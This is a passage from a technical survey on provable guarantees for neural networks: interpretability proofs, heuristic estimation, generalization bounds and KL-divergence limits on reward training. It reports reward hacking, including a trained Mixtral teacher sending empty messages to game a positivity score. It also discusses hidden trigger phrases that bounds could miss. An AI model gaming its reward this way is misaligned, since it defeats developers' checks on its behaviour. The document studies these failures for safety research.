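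The bound can grow like this even if the error does not. Suppose we know that two activations lie in a square, and each layer rotates the square by 45 degrees without enlarging it. If the proof uses a separate range for each activation, its bound after each layer is a new upright square that encloses the tilted one. Each new square is 1.41 times as wide as the last, so the bound grows by a factor of 64 in 12 layers and about 3 × 10¹⁴ in 96 (own calculation).

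Random matrices show the same gap. A large random matrix that preserves the length of a typical vector can still double the length of some vectors, so a layer-by-layer bound on 12 such matrices allows an error to grow by a factor of 4,096. If the matrices are independent, though, their product lengthens no vector by more than a factor of about six (own calculation, from a standard result on products of random matrices).

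Errors can also add up without being multiplied. The table compares the growing error above with a case where every layer adds a new error of size 1 and passes on earlier errors unchanged (own calculations).

| How errors combine | 12 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One error grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer | 130 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| New errors all point the same way | 12 | 96 |
| New errors point in random directions | 3.5 | 9.8 |

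Errors in random directions partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the depth. To rely on this cancellation, a worst-case proof has to show that no input makes the errors line up. Gross and colleagues could not find this kind of argument for four matrices.

### Modular addition and permutations

Two follow-up studies applied the method to small networks with an MLP layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 30 + 40 gives 11. They found that the MLP layer approximates the area under a curve, with each of its 512 neurons contributing one rectangle. In their main network, the rectangles differed from the true area by 3–5%. They could prove bounds of 48–70% on this difference in time proportional to the network's size, without trying every input.

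A naive calculation already gives a bound of 85%, so that is a more natural baseline for these bounds than 100%. Across the other networks that fit the explanation, the median bound was 40%, less than half the baseline. The proofs are loose because they don't account for errors that cancel, a familiar problem. Where some rectangles overlap and their neighbors leave a gap, the two errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

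Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. To prove how accurate a network is, they build an idealized version that exactly follows their explanation of how it works, then bound the difference between the two. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealized network, and its differences from the real one can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must also be right. The idealized network is so symmetrical that running it once is enough to check it for all inputs.

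The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as brute force. For most of the others, its bound was vacuous. When Wu and colleagues examined these failures, they found a real gap in their understanding. Many of the networks deviated from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires.

An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% in every case. Its proponents supported it with causal interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from those interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit. They caution that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The earlier explanation did identify some real properties of the neurons.

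### Proofs about larger networks

More recent work proves narrower statements about larger networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use automated verifiers to find circuits in image-recognition networks. They guarantee that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full network's output for every image in a small region around a chosen one. They can also guarantee this for a range of replacement values outside the circuit, which makes the choice of ablation less arbitrary. But these guarantees are local, whereas Gross and colleagues bounded accuracy over all inputs.

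In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) extend verification to sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models, including a Llama model with a billion parameters. For each layer, they construct a region containing the activations for different wordings of a sentence and prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error throughout it.

For an autoencoder at an early layer of GPT-2, the typical limit on the error was below 1 for every activation. This is not a strong guarantee, because rewording the input can change the model's own activations by a similar amount. The limits were much higher at later layers. Deliberate searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the verifier was not the only cause.

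Further training reduced the limit for one GPT-2 autoencoder by about 90%. Even then, for only two or three of the 20 most active features could Ladner and Althoff prove that the feature would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. They also warn that an autoencoder could score perfectly on this measure of stability by always activating the same features. The score is therefore meaningful only if the autoencoder also reconstructs the activations well.

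These proofs start over at each layer. Ladner and Althoff find that the bounds often become too loose to be useful when a region is carried through the whole model. They plan to verify each block of the model separately, then show that every possible output of one block falls within the verified inputs of the next. The verified input regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2, so the plan has not yet produced a proof about a whole language model.

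### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with guarantees about typical errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has worked on this idea for several years. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a "heuristic estimator", which treats quantities as independent unless someone supplies an argument that they are related. For 96 errors of size 1 with no known structure, it would estimate a total of about 9.8 instead of the worst-case 96. If someone then showed that two layers tend to make the same mistake, the estimator would have to account for this.

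Mathematicians already reason like this about questions they cannot settle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) cites Terence Tao's use of the presumption to argue that the abc conjecture in number theory is plausible. A heuristic estimate is not a bound, because the conclusion can still be wrong. It cannot be vacuous in the way a bound can, but it can be badly misleading.

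*Competing with sampling*, a post in which ARC describes its current research, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results takes a few million. But if the conditions in fact share a hidden cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate (own calculation). The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how well such connections are searched for.

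In 2025, ARC stated its goal more concretely as predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Its "matching sampling principle", as described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, is the conjecture that anything we can estimate by sampling, we should be able to estimate at least as well by using the network's structure. So, unlike Gross and colleagues, ARC doesn't require an explanation to prove a limit, only to produce an accurate estimate with a given amount of computation.

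The strongest results so far concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that predicts a given network's average output without running it on any inputs, by tracking the averages, variances and more complicated joint statistics of the neurons from layer to layer. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rare outputs, which matter most for safety.

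Random weights are a favorable case because they contain no learned structure that could push errors in the same direction. Trained networks are much harder. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC said it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. In August, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) still described matching the accuracy of sampling on these networks as "surprisingly difficult".

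ARC eventually plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This training might lower the estimate by creating connections that the estimator overlooks. ARC wants an estimator that remains accurate during such training, but has not yet built one. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

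### Details that fade at larger scales

Another way to avoid runaway bounds is to find a description of the network in which errors shrink. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, borrow this idea from renormalization, a set of methods physicists use to relate small-scale and large-scale behavior. To describe a magnet, a physicist can replace each small block of atoms with its average, then group those blocks into larger ones, and so on. With each step, some properties of the original atoms matter more to the result and others matter less. Physicists call those that matter less "irrelevant", and materials that differ only in these properties can behave identically at large scales.

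If each layer of a deep network shrank the errors it received, the total error could stay bounded at any depth. For example, if each layer reduces incoming errors by 20% and adds a new error of at most 1, the total never exceeds 5 (own calculation). This bound holds even if all the errors point in the same direction, so it doesn't assume they are independent. Applying it would require a proof that the errors shrink, which nobody has for a realistic language model.

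In a neural network, it is also unclear what should take the place of size. Candidates include the length of the text that a feature depends on and how much the activations vary in a given direction. Greenspan and colleagues also see something similar in sparse autoencoders, where a feature for scientists can split into separate features for Einstein and Turing as the autoencoder grows. They want to guarantee that, once we know the coarse features, changes to the fine details cannot alter some important behavior by more than ε.

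Greenspan and colleagues' paper sets out a research program and proves no such guarantee. It proposes a toy model to show how features combine at different scales, and then a general tool for finding these scales in real networks. They expect rigorous results first in toy models. They acknowledge that the guarantees may weaken in realistic models and that the tool could need too much compute for the largest ones.

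The method also becomes trivial if we keep averaging long enough, because everything specific to the network disappears and the description becomes as uninformative as a constant latent. Greenspan and colleagues would therefore stop averaging at the scale of the behavior they want to predict and check that the simplified description still predicts it.

A more serious safety risk is what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant variable, which fades as the scale increases but still affects the large-scale outcome. In a language model, a hidden trigger phrase might be an example. It would have almost no influence on ordinary text, so a method that ranked features by their usual influence could discard it, even though using the phrase would completely change the model's behavior. Greenspan and colleagues list such variables among the ways their approach could fail, and they stress that the choice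 of behaviors to measure must account for them.

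## Generalization bounds: a case in which growth improved them

Proofs about particular trained networks are hard to scale partly because they cover every possible input. Learning theorists usually settle for less. A generalization bound limits a model's average error on new data from the same source as its training data:

error on new data ≤ training error + gap

The gap allows for the possibility that the model merely memorized its training examples. The bound holds only with high probability, such as 95%, because the training examples could be unrepresentative by chance.

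### Bits per example

Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, like the share of wrong answers. If we pick a single model in advance and test it on n independent examples, the chance that its measured error is too low by more than g is at most e^(−2ng²). Training is different, because it selects a model that fits the examples from a huge number of candidates, and some candidates will fit by luck. If a description of each candidate takes b bits, there are at most 2^b of them. The chance that any of them looks too good by more than g is then at most 2^b·e^(−2ng²). Setting this to a small fixed probability and solving for g gives, for large b,

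gap ≈ √(b·ln 2 / 2n).

A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits to describe. With 10⁹ examples, the bound on the gap is about 2.4, which is vacuous for a loss that cannot exceed 1. If we can compress the model to 10⁷ bits, the bound is about 0.06. We have to choose the coding scheme before seeing the data, since otherwise we could give the finished model a one-bit code.

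The gap depends only on the number of bits per example and reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits. A model that memorizes random yes-or-no labels needs about one bit per label. Its gap is 0.59, so the bound is no better than the 50% error of guessing (own calculations).

### Why counting parameters gave vacuous bounds

Older bounds used the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. For neural networks, this is usually at least the number of parameters, so the bounds are vacuous unless there are more examples than parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) illustrates this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A first layer of just 72 neurons has 56,448 weights (own calculation), which is more than the number of training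 images.

No bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples could be much tighter. Earlier experiments had shown that the same networks can fit random labels almost perfectly. A network trained on random labels is wrong about half the time on new data, so a bound that covers it must allow a gap of about 0.5, even for a network trained on real labels.

Dziugaite and Roy measured how precisely the trained weights had to be specified. They replaced each weight with a random value near the trained one and looked for the widest spread that kept the training error low. Their PAC-Bayes bound on the gap between training and test error depends on the KL divergence of this distribution of weights from one chosen before training. If many nearby weights work equally well, the divergence is small.

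A network with 471,000 parameters was trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The divergence was 5,144 nats, or about a sixtieth of a bit per parameter (own calculation). The bound on the network's error was 16%, and its measured error was about 3%. A network with five times as many parameters had a bound of 22%. When the labels were random, the bound rose to 135%, as it should for a network that had learned nothing that generalizes.

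These were the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples, though John Langford and Rich Caruana had used the same approach in 2001 for networks with two hidden neurons. The bounds apply only to the networks with randomized weights. They also depend on a careful conversion from KL divergence to error. Pinsker's inequality, a looser conversion, would have raised the 16% bound to about 24% (own calculation).

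### Bounds that must fail

Two years later, Nagarajan and Kolter questioned the method behind most such bounds in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). That method, uniform convergence, requires the measured error to be close to the true error for every model the training algorithm might produce, on all datasets except a small fraction fixed in advance.

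In one of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, a network learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and it did well on new points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, because its decision boundary bends around the points it was trained on.

The altered dataset is as typical a sample as the original, so a uniform bound cannot exclude all such datasets. The network's error is 100% on the altered data but close to zero on new data, so the bound on the gap between them must be almost 1. Nagarajan and Kolter proved the same result for a simple linear classifier, even when the bound covers only models that the algorithm produces and that all have low error.

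In their experiments on MNIST, several published bounds based on the size of the weights increased with the number of training examples. At the observed rates, ten times as much data would make these bounds almost five times larger while reducing the actual error by about 63% (own calculation). The problem was less severe when the networks were trained on larger batches.

The argument applies to particular examples, not to all neural networks, and it does not rule out bounds on a modified network. In the linear case, deleting the part of the classifier that fits noise leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that compression and randomized weights worked for other researchers because both techniques smooth out the small bends in the decision boundary.

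### From documents to tokens

Language models pose another problem, because their loss has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved it by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions, which caps the loss on any token. They call a bound vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from guessing at random from the vocabulary, which is 15.6 bits per token for GPT-2.

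The generalization bound for an ordinary GPT-2 model was 70.8 bits. A version trained in a highly compressed form had a bound of 12.1 bits, the first non-vacuous bound for a language model. But the compressed version often wrote ungrammatical text, and its loss on new text was 10.5 bits, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary model.

Such extreme compression was necessary because the bound treated each document as one example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token as an example instead, using a theorem that does not require tokens to be independent. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models that write well. But these bounds limit only the average loss if the next token after each context in the training text were drawn again, not the loss on new contexts.

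With two bits per parameter and a fixed dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bounds for Llama 2 were 4.3 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.5 for the 13-billion and 6.4 for the 70-billion. The largest model's bound was the worst because its description took ten times as many bits per token as the smallest model's.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for a language model, so Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict each token from the few before it by counting how often each sequence occurs. The best Markov chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2. The GPT-2 bound therefore shows that the model learned more than the frequencies of short sequences.

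### When the data grow too

Developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute increase the data along with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, calculate how the bound changes in this case. Their gap, in nats per token, is roughly

C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C + rounding error,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how unpredictably the loss varies from token to token. C is the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The rounding error is the increase in loss from storing the parameters less precisely.

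If every parameter takes four bits, C is the same for a model of any size, because the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In tests on the Pythia models, the rounding error, Σ and the training loss all fell as the models grew, so the overall bound improved. But the parts of the gap that depend only on C and V did not shrink, and they add up to about 2 nats (own calculation).

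For the whole gap to shrink toward zero, the description must grow more slowly than the number of parameters. Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in each model by adding up how much worse it predicted each training token at first than at the end. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, would then contain only ten times as much information, or a tenth as much per token. However, nobody could rebuild a model from that many bits, so the estimate did not give a valid bound.

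Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a valid description that follows the same trend. They train a "student" model on text that it generates itself:

1. The student produces a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using a random seed that anyone can reuse.
2. A "teacher" model, trained on real data, selects one of the batches.
3. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

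Anyone with the seed and the list of selected numbers can repeat the training and get exactly the same student. Recording each selection takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher and the student, which is small when they nearly agree. The length of this description of the student does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

For compute-optimal language models, the description was about one bit per parameter, and it took fewer bits per parameter as the models grew, except among the smallest. The table applies Finzi and colleagues' formula to show how much this matters. It assumes GPT-2's vocabulary, a training loss of 2.5 nats, Σ = 0.3 and no rounding error (own calculations).

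| Bits per parameter | Gap (nats) | Bound on the loss (nats) | Random guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13.8 | 16.3 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |

If bits per parameter keep falling at the same rate, the gap will approach zero, but this is an extrapolation. The bound applies to the student, not to a model trained in the usual way.

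Researchers improved on the vacuous bounds by comparing the length of the description with a dataset that grows along with the model, and by finding descriptions that grow more slowly than the parameter count. The better descriptions help even without more data. With 2 billion tokens for every model, Qiu and colleagues' bound still improved with model size, because the larger models reached a lower loss without a disproportionately longer description. But new data still matter. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, then worsened as the model began to memorize the text.

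### Tight bounds and ordinary tests

A non-vacuous bound can still be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of features it uses rather than the number of its parameters. The bound for GPT-2 was 14.8 bits, only about 5% below the level of random guessing. When calculated with less data, the bound rose to 20.1 bits and became vacuous.

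A tight bound may also fail to explain why the original network generalizes. *Position* (2025) finds that earlier compression bounds for image classifiers were tight mainly because compression had raised the training error to about the level of the test error. Those bounds then mostly reflect the quality of the compression.

An ordinary test set is usually better for someone who only wants to know a model's error rate. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data. A test set requires no allowance for the length of the model's description, because the model was chosen without using that data. With 10,000 test examples, true error exceeds test error by at most about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the model's size. If a developer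 uses the same test set to pick the best of 1,000 models, specifying the choice takes about 10 bits, which raises the limit to only 2.2 points (own calculations).

Compression bounds are most useful when the description covers only a small change to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. They first trained a large update, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's, a much better baseline than guessing, and only 6–11% below the measured accuracy. The guarantee assumes that the original model had not already learned from the same training questions, which is hard to check for public datasets.

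*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies similar bounds to models that grade answers.

### Data from the same source

Zhu and colleagues warn that their bounds fail if the deployment data differ from the training data, unless labeled examples from the new source are available. This is a serious limitation for safety, because if a hidden trigger phrase never occurs in the source of the training data, even a perfect bound could not reveal the behavior that phrase sets off.

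Rare failures are hard to rule out even when the source stays the same. When a model makes no errors in training, a tighter formula bounds the gap at about b·ln 2 / n. Even then, guaranteeing an error rate below one in a million for a model of 10⁷ bits would take about 7 trillion examples (own calculation).

The loss may also measure the wrong thing. Finzi and colleagues note that a bound on the quality of the text a model writes might be more relevant than one on how well it predicts human text. A model can predict harmful text accurately and so have a low loss. In tests by Lotfi and colleagues, the chat versions of Llama 2 had worse bounds than the original models because dialogue training had made them worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer who chose between the two versions by their bounds would pick the original.

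## Limits on divergence from a trusted model: how a budget in bits grows with length

Developers turn a language model that only predicts text into a useful assistant by training it for reward. In the standard method, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, this training can produce bad answers that score well, a problem known as reward hacking.

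To limit reward hacking, developers usually penalize the model for straying from the base policy, which is the model before this training. The trained policy π then maximizes

average reward − β·KL(π‖base),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the hope behind this penalty, which is that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy will remain very unlikely. KL divergence seems well suited to this, because it is large when the trained policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. But how rare an event must remain depends on the total divergence, which adds up over the tokens of a text.

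### The price of a rare event

Suppose a text from the base policy contains some harmful event with probability p. A trained policy can make the event certain by producing only the texts that contain it, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Each of these texts becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence from the base policy is ln(1/p) nats. This is the smallest divergence that can make the event certain, because seeing the event alone provides ln(1/p) nats of evidence that the text came from the trained policy.

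If the trusted model gives an event a probability of 10⁻⁸, a model that always produces the event can diverge from it by as little as 18.4 nats. An average divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to produce the event in every text. A limit of 20 nats is vacuous for any event that the trusted model gives a probability above about one in 485 million (own calculation).

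Making an event more common without making it certain costs much less. If it is to happen in a share s of texts, the minimum divergence is

s·ln(s/p) + (1−s)·ln((1−s)/(1−p)).

A budget of 1 nat allows the 10⁻⁸ event to happen in about 7% of texts. If the event's original probability were 10⁻¹⁶, the same budget would still allow it in about 3%. To guarantee that the 10⁻⁸ event stays below one in a million, the limit would have to be about 0.000004 nats (own calculations). A finite budget completely excludes only events that the base policy never produces, and language models normally give every possible token at least a tiny probability.

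### Budgets in longer texts

The table compares a budget of 0.02 nats per token with a fixed budget of 20 nats for the whole text (own calculations).

| Tokens | Total at 0.02 nats per token | Rarest event this total can make certain | Average per token with 20 nats in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 in 7 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 485 million | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 10⁸⁷ | 0.002 |
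| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 10⁸⁶⁹ | 0.0002 |

A divergence budget set per token grows with the length of the text and soon excludes almost nothing. A fixed total budget allows less divergence per token as the text gets longer, but the policy doesn't have to spread it evenly, and a longer text has more places where a harmful passage could start. If the base policy has a one in 10¹¹ chance of starting a harmful passage at each token, the chance that a text of 1,000 tokens contains one is about 10⁻⁸. For a text of 100,000 tokens it is about 10⁻⁶, and the divergence needed to make a harmful passage certain falls from 18.4 nats to 13.8 (own calculation).

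If divergence is penalized instead of capped by a fixed budget, the total divergence depends on how the reward grows with length. When each text gets a single score between 0 and 1 and the penalty is β per nat, the best policy diverges by at most 1/β nats, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any reward it could gain. With β = 0.05, that limit is 20 nats for a text of any length. If the model can instead earn up to one point for each of 50 replies, the limit is 1,000 nats (own calculations).

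Cohen and colleagues had trouble with such penalties. Once their model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they increased the penalty enough to prevent this, the model never started to learn, so they used a fixed budget instead.

### When the base policy is an imitation

The base policy only imitates people, so a trained policy can stay close to it and still be far from the people. Suppose people never take some action, but the base policy takes it 1% of the time (own example). The divergence of the people from the base policy is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is good by the usual training measure. But a trained policy that behaves exactly like the base policy has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the people.

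Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an idealized imitator. It combines every computable model of the people's behavior, giving more weight to models with shorter programs. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any of these models and add an instruction to switch to maximizing reward once some event E has happened.
2. Until E happens, the altered model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no amount of training data can rule it out.
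3. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the altered model keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. When E happens for the first time, the imitator therefore gives at least roughly this probability to the switch. A trained policy can switch permanently at a total cost of about Δ bits.

This divergence does not depend on how long the policy continues afterwards or on the amount of training data. More data only makes the simplest event that has not yet happened harder to describe, and this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

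The size of Δ matters, though. If the instruction took 1,000 bits (693 nats), the theorem would not show that a total budget of 20 nats permits the switch, but a budget of 0.02 nats per token would permit it in any text longer than about 35,000 tokens (own calculation).

The theorem does not apply if the base policy is the trusted policy, or if no simple, unprecedented event occurs. It shows that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if the reward omits something important. Real language models only roughly resemble the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in an experiment.

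In one experiment, Mixtral, then a nearly state-of-the-art language model, played a student. A second copy played the teacher and was trained to make the student's replies sound positive. Conversations lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, each of which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the teacher's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies, because Mixtral itself predicts more empty messages once a conversation contains several.

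The 10-nat teacher did the same less reliably. A budget of 10 nats can make a 1 in 22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the trained model was probably further from the human data than from Mixtral. An automated judge preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons.

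In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat teacher and rose for the 20-nat one, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence. The experiment shows how a small initial divergence can change the rest of a conversation, but it does not confirm the whole theorem, since silence is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to this reward.

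Total variation distance would be an even worse limit. A maximum distance of 0.01 would allow a policy, in 1% of texts, to do something that the base policy never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

### Large errors in the reward

A fixed total budget can also fail because of rare but very large errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the measured reward into the true value of an output and an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the true value is no higher than the base policy's.

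For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. If the policy produces such outputs 1% of the time, the average reward rises by about 15 points with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. One output in 10¹⁸ has an error above a million. Producing those outputs once in 100,000 texts also raises the average reward by about 15 points, but with a divergence of just 0.0003 nats. If the error instead followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require at least 112.5 nats (own calculations).

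Training leaves almost all of this policy's outputs unchanged, so it has achieved nothing despite the much higher score. In Cohen and colleagues' result, by contrast, the policy's behavior changes drastically and the divergence is moderate.

The result of Kwa and colleagues does not apply if the reward has an upper limit or its errors have light tails. If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, and the true value can be arbitrarily high, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their examples, the reward scores very good and very bad outputs correctly but makes errors on mediocre ones. Selecting for an extremely high score then favors mediocre outputs, even though the errors have light tails.

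Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only two or three hundredths of a point. Other search methods might have found more extreme scores, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

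Independence seems less likely to hold. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true quality eventually declined as training moved a model further from its base policy. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. Capping the reward would prevent their result but could create a new error. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

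### Quantilizers

A safer limit would apply to every output separately. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by measured reward, then samples one from the top share q in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the top 10%.

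A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If an event has a base probability of 10⁻⁸, a 0.1-quantilizer produces it with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. This quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An ordinary KL budget of the same size would allow the event in up to 15% of texts (own calculations). Two policies with the same KL divergence from the base policy can therefore differ more than a millionfold in how often they produce a rare event.

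Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same worst-case limit on harm can achieve a higher measured reward. A strategy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely would exceed that limit if all of the hidden harm lay in that action.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this guarantee needs a limit on how good an action's unmeasured effects can be. Otherwise, a rare and enormous benefit could offset frequent harm in the base policy, and the quantilizer might keep the harm while losing the benefit. If unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues for making this assumption about fully autonomous tasks, because their side effects can be complex.

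Carey tested quantilizers on three video-game and simulation tasks. The quantilizers did better than systems trained only to maximize the flawed reward, all of which exploited its flaws. Compared with pure imitation, they did substantially better on one task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was the only task where the guarantee applied, so a good worst-case bound did not lead to better average results.

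Quantilizers have the same problem with length as KL budgets. Suppose a disaster requires eight unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 0.1 and the highest measured reward at its step. The disaster's base probability is 10⁻⁸, but a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each action separately takes all eight every time. The total divergence is 8 × 2.3 = 18.4 nats, which is the minimum needed to make the disaster certain. If the quantilizer instead chose among complete plans, the disaster's probability would be at most 10⁻⁷ (own calculation).

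*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming the costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm. This extension would not cover the eight-step disaster, where the harm depends on the whole sequence.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) also objects that nobody knows in advance which value of q is safe, and that reducing q may seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails. The guarantee is vacuous if q is no larger than the base policy's probability of harm. The paper also objects that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize.

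### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, a widely used method, resembles quantilization. It samples n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. An answer can be kept only if it is among the n, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely. With n = 1,000, an event with a base probability of 10⁻⁸ has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ (own calculation).

Researchers often state the divergence of best-of-n as exactly ln n − (n−1)/n nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper limit. For example, if there are two equally likely answers, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however large n is. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the same answer rarely appears twice.

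For n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion answers (own calculations). The limit doesn't depend on the length of the answers, as long as the method chooses among complete ones. If it chose the best of n candidates for each paragraph, the possible increase in an event's probability would again multiply with each paragraph.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the reward model's errors can still add a term of about √(n·ε²) to the loss in true reward, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base policy's answers. The term follows from the limit on each answer's probability, which keeps the average squared error from growing by more than a factor of n. If a typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the term is 0.1 for n = 100 and 1, the whole scale, for n = 10,000 (own calculation,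 ignoring constants).

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows as fast as this bound allows, so the bound reflects a real danger. In one of their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

### Penalizing the ratio itself

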